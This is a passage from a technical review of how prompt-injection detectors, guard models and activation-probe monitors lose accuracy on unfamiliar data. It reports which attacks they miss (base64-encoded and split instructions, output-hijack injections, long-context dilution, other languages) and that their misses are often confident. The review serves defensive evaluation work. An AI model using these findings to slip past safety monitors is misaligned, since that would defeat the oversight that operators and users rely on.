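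Fomin then removed the 14 shortcut features, which should have improved results on held-out datasets if those features caused the gap. The mean AUC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The analysis also concerns the SAE probe, which was a weaker classifier under LODO (AUC 0.838) than the raw-activation probe behind the headline figure.

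In a more direct test, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. This lowered LODO performance by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. The effect differed greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injected emails, and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. About 9% of the safety probe's weight vector lay in the deleted directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. The signals that identify the dataset and those that identify an attack therefore partly overlap, and removing one damages the other. This makes reliance on dataset identity a plausible cause of the gap, though still unproven.

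### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | What it does | Change under LODO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns features that hide the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions described above | −1.75 |
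| Inverse-frequency weighting | Weights examples by 1/n, where n is the dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Weights examples by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing shortcuts | Sets 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

The first remedy trains a second classifier to predict which dataset each example came from, while the main network learns features that make that prediction fail. Fomin's summary calls this "adversarial training", a term that more often means training on attacks, but this method involves no writing of new attacks. Fomin found no setting that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds, though the search was not exhaustive.

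None of the seven methods adds any text, so their failure says little about whether more varied data would help.

### Tests that hold out only part of the shift

Many evaluations hold out a type of attack instead of a source. For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts designed so that neither an instruction's position nor words such as "ignore" reveal the label. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model scored 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when Akhi withheld three attack types from training.

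In a repeat of the experiment, the model missed only attacks of the types withheld from training. Among these, it caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction across two variables, but only 18.2% of those that disguised the text with an encoding such as base64. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2%, so the amount of data mattered little.

Akhi then added 24 examples of the split and encoded attacks to training, and accuracy on the remaining test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gain held for attacks built from templates that the added examples didn't use. But the training set contained no harmless text in those forms, and accuracy on a separate set of harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A test that paired new attacks with only familiar harmless text would have missed this drop.

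*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) holds out each of four attack families in turn and reports a mean recall of 99.98% with no false positives. The attacks in each test were new, but the harmless prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The result therefore doesn't show whether the classifier learned to detect attempts to extract a system prompt, which all four families involve, or to recognise the familiar pool and flag everything else.

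### What LODO can understate and overstate

Even LODO overstates accuracy on unseen sources when a held-out dataset has a close relative in the training data. Fomin checked this by holding out whole categories. When AdvBench and HarmBench were each held out alone, the probe caught 71.1% of their harmful requests on average, but it caught only 44.6% when both were held out together. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the drop was about one point larger when the whole category was held out than when single datasets were. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless, so some of the harmless text in held-out datasets also appeared in the training data.

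A dataset left out of the classifier's training may still be in the base model's pretraining data. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), who run LODO as a routine check on their company's detector, point out in *Gate AI* that public injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of the models that developers build classifiers on. LODO also measures performance on fixed text, so it doesn't estimate performance against attackers who adjust their wording to get past the classifier.

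In other situations, LODO overstates the accuracy loss. The deployed classifier trains on all the datasets, including any that resemble the real traffic. If only one dataset contains a certain attack, holding it out creates a coverage gap that the deployed classifier won't have. An unusual dataset can also lower the average. Goehausen and Sousa's detector did much worse on one benchmark than on the rest, which they attribute to the benchmark's role-playing structure.

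Traffic to a running service often changes more gradually than it would in a switch from one dataset to another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked jailbreaks over ten months and found that a detector's recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. That result is probably the better guide to the loss for a chatbot whose users stay much the same, while LODO is the closer match for a classifier that moves to a new product or a new kind of input.

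### Guard models on newly written prompts

Outside testers can't remove a dataset from a released guard model's training data and retrain it, so they write new prompts to test it on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 novel ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the novel ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points.

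The novel set is small and contains 135 harmful prompts and only ten harmless ones. The largest groups are 47 harmful requests presented as research and 28 presented as business tasks. By contrast, about 38% of the public prompts are harmless. Accuracy would therefore drop on the novel set for any model that is better at passing harmless text than at catching attacks, even if it caught the same share of attacks in both. Recall avoids this problem, and Young's totals are detailed enough to work it out to within a few points:

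| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Recall, public | Recall, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's loss is real, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap comes largely or entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian's recall also barely changed, but it was poor. The model missed about half of all attacks and wrongly handled a third of harmless prompts, and in 11% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, but a small gap is not much use if the model performs poorly on both sets.

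Some of Qwen3Guard's lost accuracy may also reflect disagreement about labels. Young's examples of novel prompts include "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Young reports high agreement between annotators, but two annotators could agree that this question belongs to an attack even though it is harmless under a guard model's policy. This would be concept shift, which better generalisation wouldn't fix.

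Tests from the second half of 2026 confirm that a guard model's rank depends on the source of the test data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran 35 guard models on 19 groups of benchmarks. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B detected 95% of adversarial prompts from the S-Eval benchmark and Qwen3Guard-8B detected 68%, but on prompts from the Aegis-2.0 benchmark their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.86. The team's own model ranked third overall, but fifth when they excluded the three groups of tests they had assembled themselves.

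Liu found almost no relation between prompt-injection detectors' rankings on different benchmarks. PIGuard ranked first of fifteen on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was only 0.28, though both simulate agents.

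Buyers still have little other evidence to rely on. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA in June 2026, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. Its headline ranking averages F1 over three public datasets from 2023 and 2024, which developers have had ample time to train on.

### Contamination or poor generalisation?

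A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the test prompts, which is called contamination. Young suggests contamination as one explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop but accepts that the data can't prove it. The alternative is that the model never saw the test prompts but learned patterns that hold only for prompts from similar sources.

A large drop in score on an unseen dataset doesn't always mean that the earlier test set was contaminated. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI v2 was built to detect prompt injection, and JBB-Behaviors tests for harmful requests. Fomin found that the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and 0% of plain harmful requests, so it would probably score zero on such requests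 whatever it had memorised.

If contamination were the main cause, a model should do well only on the prompts it had trained on. Liu could check this for PIGuard, whose published training data contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These include most of the text attacks from BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections with both halves and 95.1% with the test half alone. Its detection rate therefore fell by less than three points when the test was limited to new attacks from a familiar source, compared with more than ninety points on a new source. The comparison is imperfect because PIGuard had also trained on 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

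Oblakov and colleagues audited their own model in a similar way and found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 prompts overlapped with its training data. Removing overlapping prompts from the affected benchmarks lowered recall on S-Eval's attacks from 0.806 to 0.784 and changed every other score by at most 0.017. Such audits can miss paraphrases, so the true effect could be larger.

Fomin's experiment shows that a large gap can occur without contamination, since Fomin chose all the probes' training data and found no harmful prompt that appeared in two datasets. Poor generalisation is therefore the better-supported explanation for most of the losses here, though it can't be confirmed for Qwen3Guard without an audit of its training data.

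### Are the missed attacks at least uncertain ones?

A classifier that fails on unfamiliar text would be less dangerous if its scores were borderline when it was wrong, because the software could then send those cases to a person or a stronger model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested for this in ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the Deepset collection, then kept it fixed while changing the attacks.

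The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks and 69% to 97% of "hijack" injections, which are instructions placed in a document to change the form of the model's output, for example by translating or encoding it. Not all of these misses were due to the shift, because the detectors also missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in Deepset itself.

To measure how confident the detector was when it missed an attack, Biswas defined severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. It was this high partly because an attack counts as missed only if p is below the threshold. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the average p for missed attacks was about 0.001 to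 0.007, well below most of the thresholds. The detector does seem confident in its misses, but severity would be more informative for a detector with a higher threshold.

Calibration results don't depend on the threshold. If a detector is calibrated, about 20% of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are attacks. The usual measure groups inputs by score and averages the difference between the score and the true share of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on injected scams and misinformation, this error was only 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

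The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would miss every attack, yet its overall error would be only 60/838, or 0.072. Its error would be even lower if attacks made up a smaller share of the test.

The missed attacks could do harm. Biswas ran the injections on two small language models, and about two in five succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

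Recalibration can help only if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless inputs. Standard methods stretch or shift the scores without changing their order, so AUC stays the same. On the two kinds of document injection, ProtectAI v2 had AUCs of 0.44 and 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. When Biswas reset ProtectAI v2's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents in the new test, the detector missed 98% to 99% of attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% of scams and misinformation and 96% of hijacks under the same conditions. No threshold would make these detectors useful on such inputs, so they need different training.

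When Biswas prompted a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as the detector, its failure was easier to fix. With its threshold set on Deepset, it missed 80.5% of hijacks but flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, and its AUC was still 0.909. A lower threshold should catch some of the missed attacks, although an AUC of this size doesn't guarantee high recall at a low false-positive rate.

An operator needs harmless examples from the new source to choose that threshold, and labelled attacks as well to check whether the ranking still works. Measuring how different the new inputs look is not enough. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the Deepset attacks from each new set, and it did so almost perfectly for every set, including the jailbreaks that the detectors caught well.

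Confident misses also limit the two-stage systems described earlier, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes its uncertain cases to a language model. An attack that the classifier scores at 0.001 doesn't count as uncertain, so the language model would never receive it.

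## What happens when the format, length or subject of the input changes?

A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, so leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how much accuracy a classifier loses but reveals little about which difference caused the loss. Other experiments change mainly one property of the input, such as its length, author, subject or language. The effects of these changes range from almost none to making a classifier miss nearly every attack.

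### Probes that work on short prompts and fail on long ones

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They deliberately left some kinds of input out of training, and more out of the validation set they used to choose thresholds:

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
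| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary prompts also differed between the sets. Those used for training came from user traffic on one Google product. Those used for validation and testing came from another, with only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set.

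Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The team made long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to a request, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
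| Linear, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two miss rates for long attacks match whole numbers out of 231, so the linear probe apparently caught two and the attention probe 28. Both probes raised few false alarms on long prompts only because they flagged almost nothing of that length.

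Adding long prompts to the training set cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.34%, so the activations did contain the information the probe needed. However, activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerator chips' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training, which explains the 22-fold cost mentioned earlier.

### How averaging dilutes an attack

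A small example shows how a probe can score every token correctly and still miss a long attack. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens, each of which scores +4, and every other token scores −1. The probe flags a prompt if its average score is above zero. For a prompt of n tokens, the average is

(50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = 250/n − 1

At 100 tokens, the average score is +1.5, and the probe flags the prompt. The average falls to zero at 250 tokens and to −0.9975 at 100,000 tokens, while a prompt with no attack scores −1. Lowering the threshold can't help, because the scores of harmless prompts vary in practice by far more than this difference of 0.0025.

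An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. If it weights each attack token w times as heavily as an ordinary one, the average becomes

(200w − (n − 50)) / (50w + n − 50)

This is positive when n is below 200w + 50. A weight of 50 is enough for any prompt of up to 10,000 tokens, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens needs a weight of about 4,500. Training on long prompts pushes the probe toward such an extreme weight much more than training on short prompts does. That would explain why the same design went from missing 87.88% of long attacks to missing 1.34%.

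### Why taking the maximum causes false alarms

Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution. In the example, the maximum stays at +4 however much harmless text surrounds the attack. MultiMax, a version by Kramár and colleagues, has several "heads" that each score tokens differently, and it adds up the highest score from each.

The drawback is that adding text can raise a maximum but never lower it. Suppose each harmless token has an independent probability p of scoring above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens is then

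1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the rate is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 100,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but the rate still rises with length.

The MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.12% of short ordinary ones. A ten-head version flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. More heads mean more maxima that could wrongly trigger a flag, although results for some maximum-based designs also varied a lot between random seeds. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation set. That set contained no long prompts, so the choice of seed and threshold did not penalize probes that would flag most of them.

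### Changing the design instead of the data

The probe the team selected for further experiments combines the two approaches. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. In the example, any window inside the attack scores +4, whatever the length of the prompt. If the weights are equal, one harmless token that scores +4 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.5. An alarm therefore usually requires several suspicious tokens close together.

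This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. A second successful design missed 4.76% and flagged 1.72%. It came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions.

The probes never trained on long prompts, but AlphaEvolve's search used some to score candidate designs, and the team needed long test prompts to discover that the earlier designs failed. These results therefore don't quite show that a good design makes long data unnecessary. Still, a few hundred long prompts for testing require far fewer resources than a training set full of them.

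The new design fixed the problem with length but not others. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn.

Another remedy is the two-stage system described earlier, also called a cascade, in which a prompted language model classifies every case where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then transfer prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per language-model call avoided. Some transfers reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model gets wrong.

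The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its thresholds were chosen using the test results, which slightly overstates its performance.

A cascade can't make up for a probe that dilutes the signal from attacks in long prompts. In the earlier example, the long attack scores −0.9975 and long harmless prompts score about −1, so sending the attack to the language model would mean sending nearly every long prompt. The language model must also stay accurate on the shifted inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks, but the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks, compared with 11.37% of short ones.

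### From human writing to machine writing

Many classifiers are trained on social-media posts and then used on text written by a language model. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes one such classifier, a self-harm detector that IBM researchers trained on 40,000 Reddit posts. They labelled posts from a forum for suicidal people as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On held-out posts, the detector had 96.03% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.77%.

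They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal logs of language-model use. Recall fell to 35.96%, and precision fell from 98.13% to 30.19%. Accuracy rose to 99.35% because nearly all of the logged texts were harmless.

The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 self-harm texts, of which the detector caught 32, with 74 false alarms. The FPR was therefore 0.37%, lower than on Reddit. Precision fell, but the lower rate of self-harm in the logs is enough to explain that. At that rate, a detector that kept its Reddit recall and FPR would have had a precision of about 20%, worse than the 30% observed. The change in writing harmed the detector mainly by lowering its recall.

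Zhang and Ren proposed two explanations: machine-written text differs from human text, and people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. To test the first, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall on the paraphrases fell to 69.85%, while the FPR barely changed, at 1.87%. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 for similarity to the originals, which Zhang and Ren took as proof that the meaning was the same.

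That conclusion is too strong. One of the two published examples keeps only part of a longer post and drops the writer's remark about feeling alone, yet its similarity score is 0.91, so some of the lost recall probably comes from missing content. A paraphrased Reddit post also isn't much like a chatbot's answer, so the experiment is better evidence that the detector is sensitive to rewording than that it is sensitive to machine authorship.

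Their fix addresses the second explanation. They ran the detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates and balancing the selection, they added these texts to the training data as a third class, "neutral". They later merged the neutral and harmless classes, so the detector still gave a yes or a no.

| Detector | Self-harm texts caught in the logs | Precision in the logs |
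|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| With neutral log texts as a third class | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Neutral log texts instead of teenagers' posts | 95.5% | 75.2% |

Recall improved even though all the self-harm examples still came from Reddit. A plausible reason is that the original detector had learned to tell two forums apart. Once the harmless examples included ordinary requests and answers, that distinction no longer fitted the data, and the subject of self-harm became a better signal. Zhang and Ren did not test this explanation. They also don't say whether they kept the neutral training texts separate from the test logs, so overlap may explain part of the gain in precision.

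### Specialised subjects

A request can also be harmful in a way that only a specialist would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the prompt asks for help misleading people about that risk.

They built training and test sets for finance, medicine and law. From Wikipedia they took 2,646 technical terms, then had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. A year earlier, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, had tested 19 guard models on eight subjects, using rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents. Their safe examples keep the topic of the unsafe ones but comply with the rule. Several guard models appear in both studies. The F1 scores on prompts of three of them differ widely:

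| Guard model | Private messaging, POLY-GUARD | Finance, POLY-GUARD | Law, POLY-GUARD | Finance, ExpGuard | Law, ExpGuard | Medicine, ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.387 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.385 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 0.612 | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.691 |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.848 | 0.880 | 0.810 |

ShieldGemma does very poorly on finance in both studies. But WildGuard does better on finance than on private messages, so a specialised subject isn't always harder for a general-purpose guard model. Law is harder than finance for WildGuard in one study and easier in the other. A guard model's score on "law" evidently depends on who wrote the legal prompts and which rules they applied.

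Some of these failures are concept shift rather than gaps in coverage, because the test and the guard model follow different policies. LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 of 0.835 on cybersecurity but 0.053 on rules that Kang and colleagues took from the EU's AI Act. If a developer's hazard list doesn't include a practice that the Act forbids, the guard model may be working as intended when it allows that practice.

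Choi and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of subject coverage, because they trained their own guard model with and without the specialised examples. Leaving out those examples lowered its F1 from 0.933 to 0.853 on prompts from their specialised test set, but only from 0.857 to 0.851 on average across six public benchmarks. So the added data helped mainly on the subjects it covered. Without it, the model performed about as well as WildGuard, which scored 0.844.

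The specialised data made almost no difference for responses. The new model's F1 was 0.927 with it and 0.920 without it, while WildGuard scored 0.774. Most of the new model's 15-point lead must therefore have another cause.

Even the gain on prompts may be larger than it would be with real users. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so the model could have benefited from learning GPT-4o's style as well as the subjects. Specialists checked the finance labels, but not those for medicine or law, and agreed closely with the labels chosen by three language models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Lawyers might disagree about whether one of the legal prompts labelled harmful, a request for ways to question potential jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, deserves that label.

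Training a classifier on a subject in one format also didn't guarantee success in another. When Choi and colleagues disguised specialised requests with jailbreak techniques, their model was only marginally better than WildGuard. It was clearly better than WildGuard after they added 270 specialised jailbreaks to its training data.

### Other languages

Translation allows a more controlled test, since the same prompts can appear in several languages. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct activations from only English prompts, then tested them on machine translations into nine languages.

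They ran the experiment twice. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from an unrelated set of everyday instructions. In the hard version, both came from XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. The figures are AUCs for seven of the ten languages, including English:

| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
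| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Changing the language seems to have almost no effect on the probe's performance when the harmless prompts are unrelated to the harmful ones. When the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, the probe is nearly perfect in English but little better than guessing in Amharic. Switching from unrelated prompts to these look-alikes lowered AUC by an average of 0.017 in the three languages with the most training text available and 0.276 in the three with the least. Results were similar for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B.

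Earlier research on 23 languages, which used clearly harmless prompts, concluded that probes still detect harm in other languages and that developers mainly need to reset the threshold. Resetting the threshold would not help in Amharic, where the probes' scores barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the original wording. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same score, but their AUCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, so translation quality as measured here can't explain the difference. However, the score is based on matching sequences of characters, so a single mistranslated verb would hardly change it, even though that verb may be what makes one prompt in a pair of look-alikes harmful.

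The model needs many more tokens per word for Telugu and Amharic, and this difference accounted for about half of the remaining effect. But Hindi needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic on Qwen and lost far less. Nine languages are too few to determine the cause.

Training on more languages did not improve a harmful-input probe overall in *Latent Safety Probes* (November 2026). The study retrained the probe on ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each. Its mean AUC was 0.006 lower than that of an English-only probe on the same test items. AUC rose by 0.033 for Mistral but fell for the other three model families.

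Developers who add languages need both harmful and harmless examples in each one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model whose training data covers 46 languages, warns that treating translation as a kind of attack can teach a model to read the language or script itself as a sign of harm. The model's training data therefore includes both kinds of examples in every language.

### From simulated tools to real ones

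Developers of classifiers for agents face a similar choice between data that is easy to produce and data that is realistic. Running an agent in a real software environment takes time to set up, but a language model can generate the tool responses for almost any scenario, including one that involves a server at a power plant. In long sessions, though, the generated responses can contradict earlier events.

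Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the drawbacks of this shortcut. They work for Reflection AI, which built the probe for its own model, Beam. In an automated campaign, one language model tried to get another to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Some sessions used simulated tools, and others ran the agent's commands in an isolated container. A separate language-model workflow divided each session into passages and labelled them.

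The team then trained one probe on simulated sessions and another on executable ones, and tested both on the same executable sessions. They measured performance using AUC restricted to false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on simulated sessions scored 0.892, about 0.012 lower than the other probe's 0.903 (95% interval from 0.025 lower to 0.001 higher). When the test sessions were simulated instead, the difference was below 0.001.

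Changing the model that wrote the sessions mattered more. On sessions generated by Beam, a probe trained on sessions from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897, and one trained on Beam's own sessions scored 0.926. Both probes used Beam's activations, so the difference in scores came from differences in the recorded text or behaviour.

These losses are small partly because the sessions all came from one campaign, with the same attack methods and the same labelling process. When Alfano and colleagues moved outside it, the loss was much larger:

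| Training data | Campaign sessions | Deployment and vendor sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Campaign, deployment and vendor | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Both training sets had about 320,000 labelled passages, so the gain of 0.138 came from the mixture of sources. Mixed training reduced performance on the campaign's own sessions by only 0.007. But the probe with mixed training still did worse on deployment and vendor data, so that data may also be harder to classify.

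The false-alarm rate also varied by source, even for the final probe, which had trained on all of the sources. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions overall, the probe flagged 2.48% of harmless campaign sessions, 6.93% of harmless deployment sessions and 9.64% of harmless sessions from one vendor, Handshake. An operator who relied on the campaign figure would see almost three times the expected false-alarm rate on the deployment sessions.

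Alfano and colleagues also tested the final probe on a change of length in the opposite direction from Gemini's. Half of its training sessions had more than 18,600 tokens, but this test used isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. The probe scored 0.867, below the 0.877 to 0.893 of three prompted language models that it had beaten on long agent sessions. At the 5% setting, it had the highest recall of the four, 78.7%, but it flagged 5.73% of harmless security requests, compared with 2.27% to 3.33% for the language models.

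## Why is harmless text that resembles an attack flagged, and does adding such text to training help?

Classifiers flagged harmless text because of the words it contained well before anyone built one to detect prompt injection. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a model that scores comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

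The training data explain why. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing the word was toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing the word was therefore more likely to be toxic than not, and the training data included few harmless comments that used it.

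Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and looked for those over-represented in toxic comments. For each of these, they added harmless text until the toxic share among texts with the term matched the share in the whole dataset. By the figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 additions. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. The problem had arisen because harmless comments with these terms were scarce, so they took passages from Wikipedia articles instead and assumed these were harmless. People checked 1,000 passages and judged 99.5% of them harmless. The team added 4,620 passages in total to 127,820 comments.

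To check that any gain didn't come merely from having more data, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random article passages. They trained ten copies of each model and tested them on 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. Their main measure adds up how far the false-positive rate for each term t lies from the overall rate:

Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

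| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in FPR between terms | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Differences in FNR between terms | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from harmless uses of the identity terms. The differences in FPR shrank by 29%, so most of the bias remained. A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these totals probably cover all ten copies. If so, the average term's FPR differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and about 10 after it. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed both the bias and its reduction.

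### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Prompt-injection detectors react in a similar way to words such as "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. They ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and human reviewers checked that none contained an injection.

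The table shows how detectors available in 2024 performed on NotInject, on other harmless prompts and on attacks from two other benchmarks:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
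| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |

All four open detectors classified less than 60% of NotInject correctly. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, but the comparison means little because NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Trigger words explain only part of the failure of Fmops, Deepset and Prompt Guard, which also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. The evidence that trigger words cause false flags is clearer for ProtectAI v2, which flagged 24% of prompts with one trigger word, 52% with two and 54% with three.

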